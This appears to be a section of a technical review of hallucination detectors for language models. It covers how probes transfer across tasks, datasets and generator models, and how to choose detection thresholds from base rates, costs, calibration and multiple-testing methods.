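Obeso and colleagues also tested their main probes, trained on a mixture of long answers and trivia, on two kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. One was HealthBench, which contains medical requests that call for long answers. The AUCs on HealthBench were almost the same as on the original long answers (0.91 compared with 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B with adapters). This test covered a new topic but used the same kind of answer and method of labelling as the original.

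MATH, a set of competition problems, is a bigger change because a wrong solution may not contain any invented name or date. The linear probes had AUCs of 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 for Llama 3.3 70B, and adapters raised both to 0.88. These scores were well above guessing, but semantic entropy also reached 0.85 for the smaller model without needing labelled errors.

Solution length may explain part of the mathematics result. Each solution receives the score of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions have more chances to score high. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions and also produce more errors. Comparing solutions of similar length would show how much of the signal remains.

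### Why the results disagree

These results are compatible because the studies tested different changes, some much smaller than others. Simhi and colleagues' probes transferred well between prompt settings, but the questions came from the same datasets. Going from long factual answers to trivia changes the format, but both tasks require factual knowledge, and Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer between factual datasets.

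The studies do disagree on mathematics, where Azizian and colleagues' probes for other tasks did poorly. The breadth of Obeso and colleagues' training data might explain the difference, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained on six different datasets and still did poorly on the seventh. Orgad and colleagues' probe for Llama 3 8B, trained only on TriviaQA, had an AUC of 0.83 on mathematics, while the probe trained on mathematics had an AUC of only 0.58 on TriviaQA. A probe trained on a narrow set of factual questions can therefore work on mathematics, though apparently not for every model and set of problems.

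The kind of label and where the probe reads activations may matter more. Obeso and colleagues labelled individual names and dates, so their probes learned from activations at the error. Dubanowska and colleagues gave each response a single label and trained their linear probes on its last token. If a 150-word response contains one unsupported detail, the activations at the end may contain little information about it.

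Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested probes on RAGTruth with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Averaging the activations over all tokens of a response raised the AUC by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with using only the second-last token. A probe with thousands of weights could almost memorise its 15,090 training examples. For the largest model, its AUC was close to 1 in training but only 0.80 on new responses. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers, or penalising large weights more strongly, removed most of this gap. Some of the failures in earlier studies may therefore come from the design of the probes rather than the activations.

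Whether an error is about facts or about a source also seems to matter. Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes to catch contradictions of a supplied text. A summary can name a real person and a real date and still contradict its article, so the names need not look suspicious. Rathmayr and colleagues trained some probes on up to 428,619 answers to factual questions, labelled right or wrong without any source. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on the much smaller RAGTruth set. The two groups of probes also differed in other ways, but a gap of 0.08 to 0.21 remained when Rathmayr and colleagues removed the largest of these differences.

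This cannot explain why Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors failed between RAGTruth and SQuAD, since both involve a source. Rathmayr and colleagues did achieve such a transfer. Their probes trained on RAGTruth had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

The question-answering result needs caution because Dahlem and colleagues found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer. Longer responses are also more often hallucinated in RAGTruth's question answering (an AUC of 0.71 for length), so a probe trained there could have learned to respond to length. In RAGTruth's summaries, length barely predicts hallucination. Rathmayr and colleagues showed that length explains little of their score on RAGTruth, but that check does not cover HaluEval.

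### Two ways to change the model

One way to apply a detector to another model is to keep the probe in the model it was trained on and run that model on text the other model wrote. This works even if the other model is a closed commercial one, because the detector needs only the text. *Too Consistent to Detect* used its second model this way.

In the second, someone applies a probe's weights from one model to the activations of another. There is little reason to expect this to work. Qwen2.5 3B has 2,048 activations per token and Qwen2.5 14B has 5,120, so weights from one would not fit the other. Even in two models of the same size, the thousandth activation may represent different things. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test this but expect it to fail.

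The researchers accidentally loaded the same model with a different numerical precision than in training, and the probe's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A company that compresses its model to save memory should therefore retest its probe, even though the model is nominally the same.

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a detector works on text from other models, using five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a probe with adapters on each model's own answers and used it to score answers from the other four. The AUCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better overall, but they also had more adapter weights, which may explain part of the advantage. Text from smaller models was easier to check, possibly because a small detector lacks the knowledge to verify correct details in a larger model's answer.

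Labelled data also carried over from one model to another. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own answers, with differences of at most 0.02. Labelling is the expensive part of building a probe, and a developer who switches models can avoid repeating it by running the existing labelled texts through the new model and training a new probe on the resulting activations.

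### One probe for six generators

Rathmayr and colleagues designed their detector for text from any generator. A separate model, called the observer, reads the source, the question and the finished response. The detector averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over the response's tokens, and a linear probe turns the average into a probability that the response contains something the source does not support.

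Four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.879 and 0.894 on RAGTruth, so the smallest did nearly as well as the largest. When asked directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, the same models had AUCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. This comparison used a single prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

The next table shows results for each generator, with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer. LettuceDetect is a smaller classifier that marks unsupported passages. The last column combines its score with the probe's.

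| Generator | Share of responses hallucinated | Probe | LettuceDetect | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.904 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 | 0.826 | 0.896 |
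| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.924 |

The pooled scores are again higher than the averages over generators because, as Rathmayr and colleagues point out, a detector gains from recognising which generators hallucinate often. The average over the three tasks, 0.859 for the probe, is also lower than the pooled score. Neither average removes both effects, since each generator's score still mixes tasks and each task's score still mixes generators. But the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.88 within every task, so it does much more than identify the task.

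All six generators also appear in the training data, so the table does not show how well the probe would work on a new generator. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with one generator left out at a time. With the amount of training data held constant, this changed the average AUC by less than 0.005 for every observer.

Every prompt in RAGTruth went to all six generators, so the probe's training data in that test could still have included the same source and question with another model's response. In a second test, Rathmayr and colleagues also removed the test prompts from training. The average AUC fell by 0.003, and the changes for single generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. In a third test, they kept the generator but varied the mix of training data, and the AUC changed by only 0.001. They conclude that an unseen generator lowers the AUC by at most about 0.02.

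This limit applies only to generators like the ones tested. All six date from 2023, and three are versions of Llama 2, so removing one of those still leaves two close relatives in the training data. A model from 2026 might make rarer and subtler errors, and testing on RAGTruth does not measure how well the probe would detect them.

The results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are a warning here. The AUCs are above 0.8, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 the F1 score is only 0.40 for both. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

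F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4 hallucinated in 42 of 450 responses. A detector with an F1 of 0.40 could, for example, catch 29 of these and raise 75 false alarms, giving a recall of 69% and a precision of 28%. Combining the probe with LettuceDetect raised F1 to between 0.56 and 0.58 on these two generators. A threshold chosen on error-prone models may therefore not suit a more reliable one, even when AUC transfers well.

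### A detector trained on one model's mathematics

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained whole models as detectors instead of adding a probe to an unchanged model. Their detectors, based on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, score every token in a solution. The training data were mathematical solutions by GPT-4o mini in which four other models had marked the errors. These errors include wrong intermediate results and faulty reasoning, so "hallucination" here covers more than invented facts.

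They report F1 over the tokens of wrong solutions, on a scale from 0 to 100. For correct solutions, they report the share of tokens the detector rightly left unflagged. The table shows the F1 of the largest detector before and after they added mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash and code by both models to the training data.

| Test material | Trained on GPT-4o mini's mathematics | Trained on the mixture |
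|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by GPT-4o mini | 65 | 65 |
| Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 42 |
| Code by GPT-4o mini, two benchmarks | 49 and 41 | 74 and 70 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash, two benchmarks | 22 and 28 | 68 and 57 |

Min and colleagues report that the detector also worked well on mathematics by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B. It did worse on Gemini's solutions, with an F1 of 41, and adding some of them to the training data raised that by only one point. If unfamiliarity with Gemini's style were the main problem, those examples should have helped more. Gemini's errors may be harder to find, or the models that marked them for training may have missed many.

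On code, by contrast, training examples raised F1 by 24 to 46 points. The original detector had evidently learned to find some errors in code, but not most of them. False alarms also increased. The share of tokens wrongly flagged in correct code rose from about 1% to 5–6% for GPT-4o mini and from 2–5% to 9–10% for Gemini.

Min and colleagues also tried merging the weights of separately trained detectors, which avoids retraining on all the data. This helped with code but reduced F1 on GPT-4o mini's mathematics from 65 to about 50 or less. Including examples of the new task in a single training set was more reliable, as it was for Azizian and colleagues' probes.

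### Changes in score

For each transfer, the table compares the detector's score with that of a detector trained on material like the test material. For Obeso and colleagues' test on other models' answers, it instead compares the detector's score with its score on its own model's answers. Changes are in AUC unless the table gives F1.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
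| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe, Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | −0.17 (0.69 to 0.51) |
| Vankadaru and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | One medical dataset | Three others | −0.17 (0.86 to 0.69) |
| Probes by Orgad and colleagues, in Minut and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | One of nine datasets | The other eight | −0.25 (0.86 to 0.61) |
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Long answers | Trivia | Less than 0.05 lower |
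| Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | Long answers | About −0.10 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, four observers | Factual questions without a source | RAGTruth | −0.08 to −0.21 |
| Min and colleagues, 8B detector | Mathematics by GPT-4o mini | Code by GPT-4o mini | −24 and −29 points of F1 |
| Min and colleagues, 8B detector | Mathematics by GPT-4o mini | Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1 point of F1 |
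| Obeso and colleagues, five models | Own model's answers | Other models' answers | Usually −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, four observers | Five generators | The sixth | At most about −0.02 |

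## Choosing a threshold: errors caught against false alarms

Anyone who runs a detector has to choose a threshold for turning its scores into flags, and the AUC does not show where to set it. Someone has to check every flag, and the share that are real errors depends heavily on how common hallucinations are in the material.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a detector checks N items. The number of hallucinated items is N × base rate, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The number of correct items is N × (1 − base rate), and it flags a share of those equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the hallucinated flags by all flags cancels N:

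precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider 2% a realistic share of hallucinated references for a conference. On HALLMARK, their benchmark of references, GPT-5.1 had a recall of 0.837 and a false positive rate of 0.411 when it worked from memory. Of 10,000 references, 200 would be hallucinated at this base rate. GPT-5.1 would flag 167 of them, along with 4,028 real references:

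(0.02 × 0.837) / (0.02 × 0.837 + 0.98 × 0.411) = 0.0167 / 0.4195, or about 4%.

In September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.906 and a false positive rate of 0.154. At those rates, if about 200 of 10,000 references were hallucinated, it would flag 181 of them along with 1,509 real ones, for a precision of about 11%. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro (recall 0.476, false positive rate 0.050) and other base rates.

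| Checker | 50% hallucinated | 10% | 2% | 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 18% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 40% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 51% | 16% | 1.3% |

On a test set where half the references are hallucinated, all three look usable. HALLMARK's main test set is close to that, at 54%. The last column uses the share of fabricated references that İlter's second audit found in survey papers. The comparison is rough because HALLMARK also counts real papers with wrong details as hallucinated.

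The order of the checkers is the same in every column. The number of correct flags per false alarm is

(base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (recall / false positive rate),

and only the second factor depends on the checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision, although it misses more than half of the hallucinations, because its recall is 9.5 times its false positive rate. For Claude Opus 4.7 the ratio is 5.9, and for GPT-5.1 it is 2.0. At a 2% base rate the first factor is 1/49, so recall must be 49 times the false positive rate before half the flags are right. Even a checker with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 2%. HALLMARK's two-stage arrangement, at 3.7%, would reach a precision of about 35%.

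Precision can fall even when recall rises. When Claude Opus 4.7 changed between May and September 2026, its recall rose, but its precision at a 2% base rate fell from 18% to 11% because its false positive rate doubled.

### What a published hallucination rate is a share of

A published hallucination rate seems a natural choice for the base rate, but it may be a share of something else. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, defines the rate as

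hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate by the formula is about 12 / 21, or 57%, within a few points because of rounding. A detector would check only the answers the model gave, and about 12 / 91, or 13%, of those were wrong.

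The difference matters for precision. A detector with a recall of 72% at a false positive rate of 10%, like the best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long answers, would have a precision of 52% at a base rate of 13%. Someone who mistakenly used a base rate of 57% would expect a precision of 90%.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest at 1%. A model can get a low rate even if it knows little, by declining most questions it cannot answer, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

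These questions are also harder than most of what users ask. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that no longer separated the models. The results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0, the score at which right and wrong answers are equally common. A year later, the best net score was 67. An unchanged detector loses precision as the model it checks makes fewer errors, so an operator needs a recent base rate, preferably from a random sample of the outputs the detector will check.

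### False alarms in long answers

A detector with a seemingly low false positive rate per claim can still raise false alarms in most long answers. Suppose an answer contains 40 correct claims, and a detector wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of such answers get at least one false alarm. To reduce that share to 10%, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.26% per claim.

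In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. HALLMARK's checkers wrongly flagged real papers from ICML about five times as often as those from CVPR, so a bibliography full of ICML papers would get many false alarms. Clustering concentrates false alarms in fewer answers without changing the average, which is 40 claims × 5%, or two per answer. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every claim in an answer or none, 5% of answers get 40 false alarms each and the rest get none.

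Suppose, in a milder and more realistic case, that the detector wrongly flags 32% of claims in the one answer in ten that covers an obscure topic, and 2% of claims in the other answers. The average is still 5%, but now about 60% of answers get at least one false alarm.

Correlation also affects how many bad answers the detector catches. If an answer contains three false claims and the detector independently catches each one 60% of the time, it flags at least one in 94% of such answers. If the detector tends to catch or miss all three together, that figure falls towards 60%. The chains of errors that Chakrabarti studied, in which one invention leads to the next, could have this effect. An operator should therefore measure both rates on whole answers instead of calculating them from the rates for single claims.

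### The workload on real peer reviews

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, tested detectors on material in which errors are rare. The detectors had to find claims in peer reviews that the reviewed paper contradicts or does not support. For example, one reviewer asked why a threshold was set to 0.5, but the paper had used 0.2.

Lin and colleagues created training data by having a language model insert errors into ICLR 2024 reviews. For the test, two experts checked 1,161 real NeurIPS 2024 reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. The reviews were presumably written by people, so "hallucination" here includes human mistakes.

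| Detector | Hallucinations found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Reviews to check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 272 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 337 | 356 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 396 | 5% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found every hallucination at a false positive rate of 22.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 85% of them at 0.3%. Someone who relied on Qwen would check 272 reviews, almost a quarter of the total, or about 14 for each hallucination. With Claude they would check 20. Finding the three hallucinations that Claude missed would therefore take 252 more checks, or 84 each.

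Twenty cases are too few to settle which detector has the better recall. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 83% to 100% for Qwen and 62% to 97% for Claude. The detectors' results differ on only three hallucinations, all of which Qwen caught and Claude missed. If the detectors were equally good, three differences would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. But the difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance.

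Lin and colleagues suggest using Qwen to narrow the reviews down to 272, then having a person or a stronger model check those. If the stronger model were Claude and it judged each review as before, it would still miss the three hallucinations it missed on its own. This two-step check would save computing time but find no more errors than Claude alone.

The same fine-tuned Qwen did much better on NeurIPS reviews in which about half contained an artificially inserted error. Its precision was 87% and its recall 85%, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. At a base rate of 1.7%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 10%. Most of the fall from 87% to 7% is therefore due to the rarity of real errors, and the rest is due to a higher false positive rate on real reviews.

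A separate check gave a similar result. Experts examined 200 flags from a larger set of 13,803 real reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%). Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing.

### Different recall for different types

Overall recall can hide large differences between types of error. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) looked for invented quantities in financial summaries written by Mistral 7B and by versions of it that they had trained further on financial material. Their detector searches for fixed text patterns and checks some of them against the source. The table compares its output with human labels, excluding cases where the two annotators disagreed.

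| Type of error | Example | Errors missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 13.0% |
| Magnitude: an amount without one | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 3.8% |
| Implicit: a claim without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 12.0% |

The detector uses separate patterns for the three types rather than one score with one threshold, but an operator would still run it at a single setting. Its recall over all 196 errors is 74%. If a model kept inventing amounts but stopped naming the currency, recall on those errors would fall from 99% to 53% without any change to the detector.

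Most of the missed magnitudes look easy to catch. Of the 34, 32 were in summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts, so a rule that flagged every amount in such a summary should find them. Implicit errors are harder to identify, even for people. Annotators disagreed on 40 of 150 outputs for this type, compared with 8 for overt errors, so the rates for implicit errors are the least certain.

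How often a flag is right also depends on how often the model makes errors. Six of the seven false alarms for overt errors came from the original Mistral 7B, where the detector flagged amounts that the model had correctly repeated from the source. In the full set of 240 summaries, the detector flagged 15 by this model, and Li and Liu attribute nearly all of those flags to the same mistake. The versions with further training invented amounts so often that a flag on their summaries was usually right.

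Those versions also inserted memorised phrases, such as "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million", into summaries of unrelated documents. These phrases appeared in 98% of one version's summaries and 86% of the other's, but in none of the original model's. Because these hallucinations recur, a program could search summaries for a list of known phrases and check whether the source contains the same amount.

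Recall can differ just as much when the detector is a language model. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) had a model generate nine types of hallucinated answers to questions about US company filings, and a second check confirmed 3,654 of them. Their detector missed 5.3% of regulatory errors, such as invented legal requirements, and 6.8% of wrong numbers. It missed 38.2% of reasoning errors and 46.8% of answers in the style of PHANTOM, the benchmark they built on. The length of the source made no difference. In most categories, the detector missed large departures from the correct answer more often than small edits.

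A revised prompt raised the detector's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. But about 89% of the test answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have been about 89% accurate, better than the original detector. Accuracy on such a test is therefore a poor measure of false alarms. The revised prompt also lets the detector compare each answer with the correct one, which real users do not have. An operator could in principle set a separate threshold for each type of hallucination, but the revised detector named the right type for only 56% of the hallucinations.

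### Setting the threshold from costs

If a detector gives each item a probability p of being hallucinated, an operator can derive the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Letting the item pass has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of alarm / (cost of alarm + cost of miss).

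If a false alarm wastes 5 minutes and a missed error takes 95 minutes to repair later, the threshold is 5 / 100, or 0.05. This assumes that a correct flag takes no time to handle. If someone spends 5 minutes on every flag, right or wrong, and always finds the error when there is one, the threshold is 5 / 95, or 0.053. The two formulas differ more when a check takes almost as long as repairing a missed error.

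The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of the items with a score of 0.1 are hallucinated. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger measured the average gap between each checker's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.7 but 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini had the lowest false positive rate of the twelve models. A low false positive rate at one setting therefore doesn't show that a checker's scores can be used as probabilities.

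Calibration also depends on the base rate. A score that is calibrated on a half-and-half test set is too high where hallucinations are rare. The operator can correct it by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by

(new base rate / (1 − new base rate)) / (old base rate / (1 − old base rate)).

For example, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 2% divides the odds by 49, which gives 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%. The correction assumes that hallucinated items and correct items each get the same range of scores as before.

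The choice between checkers that give only a verdict can also depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among 10,000 references with a 2% base rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would miss 105 hallucinations and raise 490 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 would miss 19 and raise 1,509. Claude catches 86 more hallucinations but raises 1,019 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra catch, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Gemini raises about five false alarms for every hallucination it catches, so using neither is best if a miss is less than about five times as bad. GPT-5.1 is never the best choice at these rates, since Claude has higher recall and fewer false alarms.

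A false alarm takes a conference time to check, and it can also lead the conference to accuse an honest author of inventing a reference. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger therefore recommend treating a flag as a reason for human review rather than a conclusion.

### Limiting the false positive rate

An operator who cannot estimate how much harm a missed error does can limit the false positive rate instead. With a single score, setting the threshold at the level that 10% of known correct answers exceed will wrongly flag about 10% of correct answers. The false positive rate rises if there are several scores and any one of them can flag an answer. For example, four independent scores that each wrongly flag 10% of correct answers will together wrongly flag 34%.

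Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a statistical method that corrects for this. It has four steps:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly, called the calibration set, and compute K different scores for each, where a higher score is more suspicious.
2. Compute the same scores for a new question and convert each to a p-value: (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set).
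3. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Flag the question if, for any j from 1 to K, the j-th smallest p-value is at most

α / ((1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × j / K.

Here α is the highest acceptable false positive rate, and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Suppose a question has p-values of 0.015, 0.018, 0.2 and 0.6. The smallest, 0.015, is above the first cut-off of 0.01, but the next, 0.018, is below the second cut-off of 0.02. The method therefore flags the question, even though neither of these two moderately suspicious scores would be enough alone.

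The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K makes the cut-offs stricter, so the limit holds even if the scores depend on each other. This is necessary here because all the scores come from the same 20 sampled answers.

If the calibration set is large enough, the false positive rate is guaranteed to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of that set. By chance, a calibration set may produce a cut-off that correct answers fall below more often than intended. For each cut-off, the probability that they do so more than 1 + ε times as often as intended must be at most δ/K². In the example above, 95% confidence requires roughly 20,000 correctly answered questions. Setting ε = 1 reduces this to about 2,000 but lowers every cut-off by 40%, so the detector catches fewer hallucinations.

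Li, Magesh and Veeravalli calibrated their main experiments on 1,000 questions, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee. They chose the cut-offs empirically to reach a false positive rate of 10%, so the results show what share of hallucinations the method catches at that rate but do not test the guarantee. The table gives recall for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a text, and on TriviaQA.

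| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording between samples | 68% | 57% |
| Semantic entropy | 51% | 81% |
| Semantic entropy with another way of grouping | 66% | 87% |
| Eigenvalues of a graph of similar answers | 63% | 86% |
| All four combined | 65% | 88% |

Shared wording was the best score on one dataset and the worst on the other. Across four models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, the combination was never more than 4.4 percentage points behind the best single score. Its main advantage is that the operator does not have to know in advance which score will work.

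The test's definition of an error suits these scores. It counted a question as correct only if at least 18 of the 20 samples resembled the reference answer, so questions the model got right only some of the time counted as hallucinations. All four scores measure disagreement, which makes such cases relatively easy to catch. A repeated error produces little disagreement and a high p-value, so it passes unflagged, and the guarantee doesn't limit these misses because it covers only false alarms.

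It does not ensure good precision either. At a 2% base rate, a detector with a 10% false positive rate has a precision of at most 17%, even if it catches every hallucination.

### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that the scores of correct answers have the same distribution in use as in the calibration set. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution, and the operator sets a threshold that 10% of correct answers in the calibration set exceed. Users then begin to ask about less familiar topics, on which the model words even its correct answers less consistently. If this raises the scores of correct answers by one standard deviation, 39% of them will exceed the threshold.

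In HALLMARK, for example, GPT-5.1's false positive rate was higher on newer papers, at 76%. If its recall stayed the same, its precision at a 2% base rate would fall from 4% to about 2%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also calibrated on 3,000 questions from CoQA and TriviaQA together, and recall improved slightly in most cases. This is weak evidence about shifts because the mixture still included questions from the dataset they tested on, and they again adjusted the cut-offs to reach 10%.

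A limit on the false positive rate can also fail for some users even when the data doesn't change, because it applies to the average over all correct answers. A detector with an overall false positive rate of 10% could be flagging every correct answer on one topic, if that topic accounts for a tenth of all correct answers.

If only the base rate changes, precision changes too, even though the limit on false alarms still holds. Precision can fall, for example, when a company switches to a more reliable generator. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had low F1 scores on GPT-4 for this reason.

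To notice such changes, an operator needs to check a random sample of recent outputs, including ones the detector did not flag. False alarms are fairly easy to measure. If a reviewer checks 300 correct outputs and the detector has flagged none of them, the false positive rate is probably below 1%. Misses take much more work to measure. With the September figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and a 2% base rate, about one unflagged reference in 440 is hallucinated, so a reviewer who checked 500 would expect to find about one.
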